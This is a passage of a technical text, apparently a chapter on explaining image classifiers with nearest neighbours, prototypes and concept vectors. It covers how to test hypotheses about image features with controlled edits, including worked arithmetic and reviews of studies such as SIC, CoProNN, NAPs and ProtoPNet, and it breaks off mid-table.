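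Lappe and colleagues fitted their models to responses to pictures of a computer-generated macaque, then compared the models' predictions for objects with recorded responses. The correlation was significantly positive at 93.7% of the sites in one brain region and 95.3% in another. The marked parts of objects often resembled limbs, tails, heads or torsos. On one object, the map for one site marked a part that matched a leg, and the map for another site marked a part that matched a torso. But the researchers chose the printed examples to show a range of features, and took them from sites where the model predicted responses to objects well. They suggest that future work test the maps by showing the marked fragments to the animals.

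### A classifier that depends on the matches

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that decides by comparing images. In the experiments, each class has three support images. To choose them, the program groups the class's training images by their representations and takes the image closest to each group's centre. The score for a class is the sum of the query's similarities to that class's three support images, divided by a fixed number, plus a constant. A person can therefore see every training image that enters the score directly, and how much each one adds.

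The network's layers are of a type called B-cos, which makes it possible to divide the score among the pixels. With the setting that Wolf and colleagues used, a unit with weights ŵ of length 1 turns an input x into

‖x‖ × cos² θ, with a minus sign if cos θ is negative,

where θ is the angle between x and ŵ. This equals |cos θ| × (ŵ · x), a weighted sum of the inputs. For x = (3, 4) and ŵ = (0, 1), cos θ is 0.8 and the output is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. The second input contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the first contributes nothing. Because every layer reduces to a weighted sum in this way, the whole network does too, although the weights are different for each image.

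These exact contributions avoid a problem with earlier prototype networks, which mark regions by enlarging a coarse grid from a late layer to cover the picture. Wolf and colleagues cite work showing that a position in such a grid need not correspond to the same place in the picture. The boxes in the 2023 user study also came from an enlarged grid, so pixels outside a box may have contributed to the match.

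The design lowers accuracy on some tasks. On dog breeds, Wolf and colleagues report 83.5% for SIC and 87.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, the figures are 79.1% and 79.8% with a different network, while on everyday objects SIC was slightly ahead, at 97.0% against 96.7%. Wolf and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be deleted one at a time, to check whether the parts marked as important are the ones whose deletion affects the network's score. SIC scored 0.72 out of 1 on this check, compared with 0.24 for ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network, and 0.76 for BagNet, which classifies small patches separately.

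### Colour, shape and texture in the same place

Even an accurate map leaves several features that the network could be using. One network might recognise a basketball by its orange colour, another by its round outline and a third by its pebbled surface. All three maps would mark the ball, and covering the ball would change all three predictions. Painting it blue would change only the prediction of the network that uses colour. A detailed map might be strongest around the edge for the network that uses the outline, but colour and texture fill the same area.

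This ambiguity arises with one of Wolf and colleagues' artificial birds. The map marks the whole length of its long beak, and they suggest that the network responds to the beak's appearance rather than only to its colour. But if the beak was the same colour throughout, a network that used only colour could also produce marks along its whole length. Their maps show which colours the network's weights match, which is a useful hint but not conclusive, because the weights could match the beak's colour in a network that also relies on its shape.

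Marks can also distract people from features that are hard to point to. The user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that, when explaining a classification, people who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines much more often than people who saw none, and mentioned colour and background less often. If the network relies on colour, a map that highlights an animal's legs could therefore make a viewer less likely to think of colour.

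Other features have no single location. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, describes an experiment in which people could use saliency maps easily when one object determined the class, but less easily when the class depended on relations between objects or on the whole scene. The review also cites three experiments in which maps became less helpful as the features that separated two classes became more alike.

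### Finding a shared direction

A program can split the similarity between images into parts that correspond to directions in the representation, instead of marking places in the images. A direction that corresponds to a named feature is called a concept vector, and researchers usually learn it from images that people have labelled. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) find the directions without labels by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each representation by adding together a few directions from a long list.

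Let v₁, …, vₙ be the directions, q the query's representation and p its neighbour's. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds both perfectly:

q = x₁v₁ + … + xₙvₙ

p = y₁v₁ + … + yₙvₙ

To measure how much concept i contributes to the similarity, the program removes it from the query and records how far the similarity falls. It then does the same for the neighbour and adds the two drops. With the dot product as the measure of similarity, the first drop is

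q · p − (q − xᵢvᵢ) · p = xᵢ(vᵢ · p)

and the second, by the same steps, is yᵢ(vᵢ · q). Adding up the first drops over all the concepts gives (x₁v₁ + … + xₙvₙ) · p, which is q · p. Adding up the second drops gives (y₁v₁ + … + yₙvₙ) · q, which is also q · p. The total is therefore 2(q · p), because the calculation counts the whole similarity once from each image.

In the football query (8, 7) and photo E (7, 8), v₁ = (1, 0) stands for the ball and v₂ = (0, 1) for the green background. The dot product of the query and the photo is 8 × 7 + 7 × 8 = 112. Removing the ball from the query leaves (0, 7) and lowers the dot product by 56, to 56. Removing it from photo E instead also lowers the dot product by 56, so the ball's contribution, the sum of the two drops, is 112. The green background also contributes 112, so the total is 224, twice the dot product.

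The calculation doesn't use the final layer, so it gives the same result for the ball network and the grass network. In the grass network, the ball accounts for half of the similarity between the photos but has no effect on the prediction.

A concept can also contribute to the similarity when only one of the images contains it. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) represents a car and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) a truck. The query contains only a truck and has the representation q = 5v₂ = (3, 4), while the neighbour contains only a car and has p = 5v₁ = (5, 0). Their dot product is 15. The truck contributes 5 × (v₂ · p) = 15 and the car contributes 5 × (v₁ · q) = 15. Both contribute because their directions overlap, as they might in a real network since both vehicles have wheels and windows. Roberts and colleagues describe such a case, in which removing a truck from one collage reduced its similarity to another collage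 that contained a car but no truck.

They tested the method on collages of four small photos and on pictures of clothing, using six networks. In the collages, removing a shared concept lowered the cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs, depending on how many photos differed. The altered representations also stayed closer to those of real images than did the representations of collages with one photo blurred, covered or replaced by noise. This is an advantage over editing pixels, because a network's response to a strange picture may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones.

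In another test, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the similarity of two images from their concept contributions. With 1,500 concepts, the formula had an R² of 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for Euclidean distance. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the average. Three alternatives scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for cosine similarity and between 0.63 and 0.85 for Euclidean distance.

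With 2,000 concepts, however, the R² fell to −14.8 for cosine similarity and −230 for Euclidean distance. The formula was fitted to only 2,400 pairs, so with 2,000 inputs it probably fitted chance patterns in them. A high R² is less surprising than it seems, because the contributions to a dot product must add up to twice the dot product whenever the reconstruction is exact. The test shows that the contributions retain information about similarity, but it doesn't check whether each direction corresponds to something a person would recognise.

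People still have to interpret the directions. In one example, which compared a query image of a striped shirt with an image of a striped blouse, concept 1184 contributed most. The four image patches that activated it most strongly all showed stripes, so Roberts and colleagues called it the stripe concept. The name is plausible, but it comes from looking at a few similar pictures, as do guesses about what ordinary nearest neighbours share. Another prominent direction, concept 1245, seemed to reflect the contrast between the garment and the background, which few people would give as a reason that two shirts are alike.

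Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss features that don't correspond to a single direction, such as relations between objects. They also don't know what removing a concept would look like in a picture, and they ran no user study of these explanations.

### Borrowing names from a labelled set

If the neighbours come from a set of images labelled by feature, their labels can name the shared feature. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, generate such a set for each task. To explain a classifier of wild bees, they worked with an entomologist to choose three features that separate five species: fuzzy orange, fuzzy yellow with black stripes, and smooth shiny dark brown. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of bees with each feature.

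The program runs these pictures and a set of random images through the classifier and stores their representations. For a new bee photo, it finds the ten nearest neighbours among them. A feature's relevance is its share of these ten neighbours, averaged over several sets of random images. The program names every feature with a relevance of at least 0.4. If six neighbours are fuzzy orange, three shiny brown and one random, it names only "fuzzy orange".

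Chiaburu and colleagues scored CoProNN by comparing its relevance values with the features that each species has. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for each of five easily distinguished animals, such as zebras and cheetahs. For the bees, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, and CoProNN scored higher than two other concept methods on four of the five species. CoProNN did worse on species with two of the features, because it usually gave only one of them a high relevance.

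These scores show that the named features fit the species, but not that the classifier used them. The pictures for the zebra class came from the prompt "white animal with black stripes", but they also show legs, a head and a body, so a zebra photo may be close to them because of its stripes, its outline or both. The search also ignores the final layer.

The user study doesn't settle whether the names help. Chiaburu and colleagues analysed the answers of 75 people, who each identified ten bees with the classifier's suggestions. Those who also saw CoProNN's explanations got 8.24 right on average, and the others got 8.05. Each person saw two wrong suggestions. People with explanations accepted 23.5% of these, compared with 29.3% for the others. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people spot wrong predictions, but both differences are smaller than their standard errors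 (calculated from the reported spread of the answers), so they could easily be due to chance.

This kind of search can only return names on the list. If the bee classifier relied on the flower under the bee, none of the three features would reveal it. The random images can show that no listed feature is present, but they don't identify what is missing from the list. The pictures chosen for each name also matter. The results were poor when the researchers explained animal photos with a general collection of labelled images, in which "chequered" included clothing and computer drawings.

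### Textures and the strength of crystals

Names are most useful when a marked region means little to the viewer. A saliency map of a dog might mark its eyes and ears, but a marked patch in an electron-microscope image of crystals just shows crystal, like the rest of the image. Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to solve this problem with pictures of familiar textures in *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength* (2021).

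The researchers had 69,894 images of crystals of a compound called TATB, made in 30 batches under different conditions. Physical tests had determined each batch's critical peak stress, a measure of its strength. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict this value from a single image, then ran 5,640 pictures from 47 texture classes, such as "dotted" and "braided", through the network.

For each crystal image and each texture picture, the program took the network's numbers at the most important location in a late layer. The Euclidean distance between the two lists measured how alike they were. For one crystal image, the nine nearest texture pictures repeatedly came from the "dotted" and "flecked" classes. To get a more stable result, Palmer and colleagues averaged the distances over all the images in a batch and all the pictures in a texture class. This gave one value for each batch and texture,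 which they correlated with the strength of the batches:

| Texture | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.84 |
| Grid | 0.83 |
| Flecked | 0.81 |
| Freckled | −0.88 |
| Bumpy | −0.90 |
| Stratified | −0.91 |
| Braided | −0.91 |

The researchers take a positive value to mean that stronger crystals look more like the texture. Their printed formula uses average distance, which is larger when images are less alike, so it would give the opposite signs. Presumably they reversed the sign in a step they don't describe.

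Palmer and colleagues suggest that dots and flecks might reflect tiny pits, which give the glue between the crystals more surface to stick to. Long lines, as in "braided" and "stratified", might reflect cracks, or layers that pull apart like shale. They find it encouraging that the results fit existing hypotheses about the material.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the images in a batch share one strength value, so each correlation is based on 30 points rather than nearly 70,000. Values near 0.9 are still very unlikely to arise by chance with that many points. But the batches were also made differently, and the manufacturing conditions could have affected both strength and texture without one causing the other.

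A further problem is that the researchers had trained the network to predict strength. Suppose its representation were just one number, the predicted strength, and the predictions were perfect. The network would also assign a number to every texture picture, however meaningless. Say it gave 9 to dotted pictures and 1 to braided ones. Batches with strengths of 2, 5 and 8 would then be 7, 4 and 1 away from "dotted", and 1, 4 and 7 away from "braided". The correlation between similarity and strength would be 1 for "dotted" and −1 for "braided", even if no crystal had dots or braids. The real representation has many numbers, but training may have arranged them largely by strength. This would also help explain why so many of the 47 textures correlate strongly with strength, whether positively or negatively.

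The labels also limit these findings, because none of the 47 texture classes describes the size or spacing of crystals. Palmer and colleagues suspect that "grid" correlates with strength because the grids in those pictures happen to match the size and distribution of the strong crystals. If so, the search found a real resemblance but returned a misleading name for it. "Flecked" and "freckled" are near-synonyms, yet their correlations have opposite signs, so the words alone don't identify the relevant property.

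Adding small pits to a crystal image and running it through the network again would test whether pits affect the predicted strength. Testing whether they affect the actual strength would require making crystals with more pits and measuring when they fail. Palmer and colleagues report neither experiment.

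## What can nearest neighbours reveal before anyone has a hypothesis?

Exploration means looking at data to find questions worth asking. For example, a developer might browse the trail classifier's results and notice rock walls among the neighbours of a path photo. Testing means checking an answer that someone fixed before looking at the data. The developer could write down "the network relies on texture" and then alter the texture in new photos to check it.

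A nearest-neighbour search can turn up something that nobody had thought to look for, because it needs only a photo, a layer, a distance and a value of k. Testing an image feature requires choosing the feature first. Someone must think of a ball before editing it out of a photo, and a concept-vector test needs pictures that show a named feature.

However, the images that suggested a hypothesis are poor evidence for it. Suppose a person can name ten features of a query image, and each appears independently in half of all photos. The chance that three random photos all show a given feature is 1/8, so the chance that all three show at least one of the ten is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. A viewer who looks for something that three photos share with the query will therefore usually find it, even if no network chose the photos.

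### Near-identical frames

Lee and colleagues found a serious mistake in their own work by exploring nearest neighbours. They at first split their 25,868 trail photos at random into training and test sets, and accuracy on the test photos was close to perfect. When they looked at the neighbours from their hybrid classifier, they were surprised to see that every test photo had almost identical training photos. They could tell the pictures apart only by comparing pixel values.

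The near-copies were adjacent frames of the same video, which the random division had put in different sets. If 60% of the frames went into training, as in the later division, a test frame had an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of having the frame just before or after it in the training set. A network could label such a photo correctly because it had seen a nearly identical one in training, and still fail on an unfamiliar stretch of trail.

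Lee and colleagues then divided the photos differently:

1. They sorted the photos by time and cut the sequence into chunks of 64.
2. They picked about 60% of the chunks at random for training and left the rest for testing.
3. In each test chunk, they discarded the first 16 and last 16 photos and kept the middle 32.

This leaves a gap of 16 frames between any test photo and the nearest training photo. It also discards about 5,200 photos, as many as it keeps for testing. The original network's accuracy was 89.1% with the new division, so the random division had hidden an error rate of about 11%.

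The gap may still be too short in places, because 16 frames from a single camera last 1.6 seconds and the hiker sometimes stood still. The test chunks also come from the same walks as the training chunks. When Lee and colleagues instead cut the data into ten long sections and tested the network on each after training it on the other nine, accuracy was significantly lower on the last section. A drone in a different forest might therefore do worse than 89.1%.

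The neighbours worked so well here because the problem was in the data. Anyone can see that two photos are nearly identical, and the order of the frames explains why. Nobody had to work out which image feature the network relied on. The problem also affected practically every test photo, so it hardly mattered which ones the researchers looked at.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels are also faults in the data, and a person can often confirm one by looking at the image. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel searched two test sets for images where deep k-nearest neighbours predicted, with high credibility, a different label from the recorded one. High credibility means that the neighbours strongly support the prediction.

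The search found mislabelled images, including a handwritten 4 labelled 9 and a house number 5 labelled 1. It also found ambiguous ones. One digit looked like a 5 that the writer had corrected to a 0, and in two house-number photos the label matched a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. The same search found no wrong labels among the traffic signs.

Papernot and McDaniel printed some of the images but didn't report how many of the disagreements were labelling mistakes, so it is unclear how many images someone would have to check to find a mistake. The search can also miss mistakes that recur. If many sixes in the training set are labelled 0, the neighbours of a test six may be labelled 0 too, and the search then won't flag the test six if it has the same wrong label.

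### Groups of images that a layer treats alike

A neighbour search starts from one query, so the person still has to choose which photo to ask about. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, removed this choice by sorting a whole collection into groups with similar representations. Their program works on one layer at a time:

1. It runs the images through the network and records the layer's output for each one.
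2. In a convolutional layer, it averages each unit's outputs over all positions in the image, so that an animal in the top corner counts the same as one at the bottom.
3. It divides each unit's values by that unit's largest absolute value in the collection. Otherwise a unit that ranges from 0 to 10 would affect the distances far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1.
4. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of at least five images by Euclidean distance and leaves out images that fit no group.

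In a network for handwritten digits, the first layer already separated left-leaning, right-leaning and upright 1s. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, one group of images showed people holding fish. At the prediction layer, some groups of images classified as fish also showed only fish in people's hands. Bäuerle and colleagues then checked the ImageNet training photos of tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all showed someone holding the fish.

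This grouping suggests that the network may recognise a tench partly by the person, but a network that used only the fish's scales could also group these photos together. Checking would require photos of tench under water, or of people in the same pose without a fish. Bäuerle and colleagues likewise describe concept-vector tests as suited to testing rather than discovery, and suggest using their groups to find concepts for those tests.

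The groups depend heavily on which images are used. For the ImageNet networks, Bäuerle and colleagues usually used 1% of the training images, or about 12 per class. A feature that appears in one in ten photos of a class would then appear in about one of the 12, too few to form a group. They also found that early layers produce fewer groups, which are harder to interpret. Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on names for a selection of the groups, but the researchers warn that people can agree on a concept that isn't what the network detects.

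### One neuron, three meanings

Such agreement can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They looked for the sentences that gave the highest values for one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221.

The neuron's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

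To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how they had chosen the sentences. Some sets had the highest values for a neuron. Others had the highest values in a random direction, a mixture of all 768 numbers with no special role in the network. The rest were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set:

| Sentences shown | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
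|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest in a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern isn't evidence of a meaningful part of the network. Annotators saw patterns even in random sets, in about a third of their individual judgements (19 of 58, last row). Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

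Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy different regions of the model's representation. Another cause is that the sentences at the top of a list are often near neighbours. Similar sentences lie close together, so these neighbours share a topic whether or not the neuron responds to it.

The same thing could happen with pictures. Suppose a number in an image network responds to green. The images that give it the highest values might all show football pitches in a collection of sports photos, or frogs on leaves in a collection of animal photos. It would be wrong to conclude that the number represents football pitches or frogs. Nearest neighbours carry a similar risk, since they too can only come from the stored collection.

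Some patterns do carry over from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. In 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency changed in the same direction in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. The researchers therefore recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

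### A cue that nobody suspects

Developers often hope that explanations will reveal a spurious cue, an image feature that goes with a label but has no real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks trained on images to which they had deliberately added such cues. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of a child's hand from before puberty. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

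The researchers confirmed that each spoiled network relied on its cue by adding the cue to images of other classes. They counted a network as flawed if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as sound if every cue switched less than 10%. They therefore knew which feature was responsible, unlike in most user studies of explanations.

They ranked training images by influence functions rather than by similarity. More of the top-ranked images contained the cue when the query did too. For queries without the cue, a statistical test found no difference between the flawed and sound networks. That test compared the share of top-ranked images from the query's own class, a crude measure because it ignores what the images show. Still, a viewer who looks only at X-rays without tags is unlikely to discover that tags matter.

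Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible cues and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
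| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-vector test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw training images gave the flawed and sound networks the same median rating, with or without a warning. Without a warning, they were less willing to recommend either network than people who saw no explanation, so the images seem to have made people more doubtful in general. Participants rejected the flawed network only when they had both a warning that named a possible flaw and a concept-vector test to check for it.

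These results don't transfer directly to nearest neighbours, since influential images and similar images can be quite different. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes how general the results are. It compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" at revealing unknown spurious cues. But a developer who has only one network, and doesn't know whether it is flawed, has no clean network to compare it with.

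Among the trail photos, nearly every test photo had a near-copy, but a cue might appear in only one image in a hundred. Someone who inspects 50 random queries then has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one such image, and needs to inspect about 300 to reach 95%. They also have to notice the cue. Adebayo and colleagues found the blurred background hard to detect with saliency maps and concept-vector tests, even when they knew to look for it.

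### How well people read the top images

More recent studies have measured how well people understand a feature from the images that activate it most. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) began *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by checking a common test. In this test, a person sees images that strongly activate part of a network and images that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. A person who guesses would be right 50% of the time on average.

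The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a second network. They could rule out an answer because it resembled the barely activating images. For instance, they might see that the feature wasn't corn without knowing what it was. A score of 60% on this kind of test can therefore mean that people learned nothing from the top images.

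In their main study, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature appeared in a new image or to describe it in words. Each person saw nine top images with heatmaps and an artificial image made to activate the feature. The analysis covered 377 participants and six networks. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet they were least accurate at locating those features, scoring 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for the best network. Their descriptions of DINOv2's features also agreed least with one another. Confidence ratings differed little between networks, so this result is mainly a warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

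Networks whose features covered small areas of the image tended to score better. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result makes sense because a ball is easier to point to than dim light or a camera angle. People exploring a set of neighbours may therefore be more likely to suspect objects than lighting.

A name such as "water" may fit a feature's top images and still be too broad to predict what else activates the feature. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a small survey in which people named two features from their top images, then predicted how strongly parts of other images would activate them. Most people chose "branches" and "water", as did a language model. Their predictions were only moderately accurate, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the true values. The feature was absent from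 six of the 20 images, and only seven of the 16 participants recognised this in all or almost all of the six. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions.

Language models can now name features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach, in which a program collects the images that activate a feature most strongly and a model describes them. This saves labour, but a model that sees only these images, like a person in the same position, can't tell which of their shared properties are also common in other images.

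### Choosing the images to look at

Viewers should see random images alongside the neighbours, preferably without knowing which are which, as in the BERT study. This helps them judge whether a feature the neighbours share is common anyway. Some of the random images should come from the predicted class. If 90% of a training set's football photos show grass, three random football photos will all show it about 73% of the time, so grass in all three neighbours would be a weak reason to suspect that the network uses it.

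Neighbours from other classes can rule out a hypothesis. The football neighbours in the earlier example all showed a ball on grass, so they were equally consistent with the ball network and the grass network. Suppose the training set also has a photo of a swimming pool on a lawn, with a ball number of 0 and a green number of 8. It would be the query's nearest "swimming" photo, at a distance of 8.06. The ball network labels it "swimming", so a green background isn't enough for that network to predict "football". The grass network labels it "football", which shows that it doesn't need a ball to make that prediction. To draw either conclusion, the viewer needs to see the network's prediction for the photo as well as the photo's recorded label. A list restricted to the predicted class, such as the one Papernot and McDaniel printed for a photo of a man throwing a football, can't include such a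 photo.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a similar contrast in one prompt, which pairs images that activate a feature strongly with images that activate it weakly and asks what distinguishes them. Asking for a description is better than asking for a choice between two pictures, since people can choose by elimination.

The search is also worth repeating at several layers, because each may suggest a different feature to test. An early layer may match photos by a white background and a late one by the kind of object. But searching more layers also makes it more likely that some pattern will appear by chance. A viewer who sees patterns in a third of random sets, as the BERT annotators did, would see them in about three of ten sets of random images. Anyone who tries ten layers should therefore record the results from all ten, including those that suggested nothing, and write down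 the suspected feature before opening the images reserved for testing it.

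## How is a hypothesis about one image feature tested?

A developer who sees a ball in every neighbour of a football photo may suspect that the network relies on the ball. To test this, the developer needs a hypothesis that names one image feature and predicts how the output will change when that feature changes, and some possible result must count against it. An example is "on football photos that the network labels correctly, removing the ball will change the label more often than removing something else of the same size". If both edits change the label about equally often, that counts against the hypothesis. "The ball plays some role" is too vague to test because it fits almost any result.

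Changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed is a much older method than neural networks. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a hiring study. Researchers sent university faculty résumés for a lab manager job that were identical except for the name, which was either John or Jennifer. The faculty were significantly more likely to favour John, and only the name could explain the difference. It is harder to change one feature of a photo without altering anything else.

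### Changing the image

The most direct test edits held-out images, which are images that nobody used to form the hypothesis:

1. The developer makes a copy of each image with the feature removed or altered. This is the target edit.
2. The developer makes a second copy with an edit of the same size and kind somewhere else. This is the control edit.
3. The network labels the original and both copies.
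4. The developer counts how often each edit changed the original label.

The control is necessary because some photos are so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any change alters their label. Suppose the developer tests 100 held-out photos and gets these results:

| | Control changed the label | Control did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the ball changed the label | 8 | 30 | 38 |
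| Removing the ball did not | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

In 66 photos, both edits had the same result, so these photos don't help to show which edit has more effect. In the other 34, only one edit changed the label. If the two edits were equally likely to do so, each of these photos would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 4, in either direction, is

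p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + C(34, 2) + C(34, 3) + C(34, 4)] / 2³⁴ = 105,912 / 17,179,869,184 ≈ 0.000006

where C(34, i) is the number of ways to choose i photos from 34. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference, but the p-value doesn't measure how large the difference is. Removing the ball changed 26 more labels per hundred photos than the control did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 36. The ball was responsible for the label in some photos, but removing it left 62 labels unchanged, so the network doesn't always need a ball to recognise football.

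The calculation assumes that the photos are independent. Counting a hundred adjacent frames from the hiker's camera as separate results would make the p-value far too small.

An unchanged label doesn't always mean that the network ignores the feature. Suppose a network's football score is the larger of the ball number and the green number, and it predicts "football" when this score is above 5. For the earlier query at (8, 7), removing the ball leaves a score of 7 and removing the grass leaves a score of 8. Neither edit changes the label, but removing both does. A developer who suspects that one feature can support the label without the other should also edit them together. Recording the score also helps, because here it falls from 8 to 7 when the ball is removed.

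If removing the ball from a photo changes the predicted label, the ball was necessary for that prediction. Adding a ball to a swimming photo tests whether the ball is enough to change the prediction to "football". Adebayo and colleagues added features in this way to check that their networks relied on the planted cues.

### Edits that change too much

Covering the ball with a grey square adds an object that may not have appeared in the training images, so a changed label could be a response to the square rather than the missing ball. Placing a control square of the same size elsewhere in a second copy of the photo helps, because both copies then contain a square. The control is still imperfect if the ball is in the centre and the control square is in a corner, where the network may respond less to everything.

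Filling the gap with grass looks more natural, but the edit then changes two features, because it adds grass as well as removing the ball. If the label stays the same, the extra grass might have made up for the missing ball. The developer can partly solve this problem by trying several fillings, such as grass, sand and part of the crowd. If each one changes the label, the missing ball is the most likely reason.

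The choice of control also affects the conclusion. If the control edit removes a patch of empty sky, a large difference shows only that the ball matters more than the sky. Testing the ball's colour by painting it blue requires a different control, such as painting an equally large part of a player's shirt blue.

Some features can't be changed without changing others. Replacing a green background introduces another background with its own colour and texture. Brightening the lower half of a trail photo to test for lighting also alters its colours and may reveal details that were hidden in shadow. Such tests support only a broader claim, such as that the network depends on the lighting or on something that changes with it.

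### Testing what a prototype responds to

Researchers have used edits to find out why a network treats two image patches as similar. Their usual subject is ProtoPNet, the network from *This Looks Like That* (2018). Each of its prototypes has the same representation as one patch of a training image. The network finds the closest patch in a new photo and turns the squared distance d into a similarity score:

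g = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weighted sum of these scores gives the score for each class.

*This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. But the network might be matching the stripe's colour, shape or texture. To help viewers tell which, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several training patches for each prototype. If the patches have the same shade of blue but different shapes, a viewer has reason to suspect that the network is matching colour, although this comparison only narrows down the hypotheses and doesn't test them.

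Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did edit the images. They trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes to identify 200 bird species, then made five altered versions of each photo:

- For contrast, they blended the photo with its average grey.
- For saturation, they blended it with a black-and-white version of itself.
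- For hue, they shifted every colour.
- For shape, they warped the photo along a wave.
- For texture, they used a noise-removal program to smooth out fine patterns.

The importance of a characteristic for one photo and one prototype is the drop in similarity, g − ĝ, where g is the score before the edit and ĝ is the score after it. For example, if changing the hue raises the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.5, the score falls from log 11 ≈ 2.40 to log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the importance of hue is 1.30.

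To describe a prototype in general, the researchers averaged these drops over all the training photos, giving more weight to photos that resembled the prototype. Suppose three photos have similarity scores of 4, 3 and 0.1 and drops of 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The plain average is 0.67, but the weighted average is (4 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0) / 7.1 = 1.01. The third photo barely shows the prototype, so it hardly affects the weighted average.

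Some prototypes were misleading. One showed a bird's red, webbed feet. Hue was its most important characteristic and shape mattered little, though a person might have taken it to represent the webbing. The test photos of other species that matched this prototype best also had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue had little importance for it. Its best matches, which included birds with black eyes, shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

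A fair comparison requires the five edits to be equally strong. Nauta and colleagues adjusted them until each moved the network's representation of the training photos by the same average distance, which plays a similar role to a control edit of equal size. But a characteristic that barely affects the network's representation then gets a stronger edit in the pixels. The scores can therefore show that a prototype responds more to hue than other prototypes do, but they are a poor guide to whether the network as a whole is more sensitive to hue or to texture.

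The researchers acknowledge that the edits also overlap, since removing noise can soften outlines as well as texture. Their check of whether the scores generalise is hard to accept as printed, because they report no significant difference between scores from the training and test photos but give tiny p-values, which would normally indicate a difference. A drop in similarity to one prototype also need not change the predicted species, so the method explains why an image matches a prototype rather than why the network predicts a species.

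Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, edited photos in ways that people could hardly see. In one test, the edits made ProtoPNet match a bird's-head prototype to the bird's stomach, although the predicted species was still correct. Such edits could misplace at least one of the top five prototypes in 99.5% of the photos tried with one version of the network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist the edits reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by about 20 percentage points.

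Their other test is closer to something that could happen by accident. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed the training photos of those species as JPEG files, as if the photos had come from a different source. They then tested three networks on photos compressed in the same way and on the original photos:

| Version of ProtoPNet | Same compression as in training | Original photos |
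|---|---|---|
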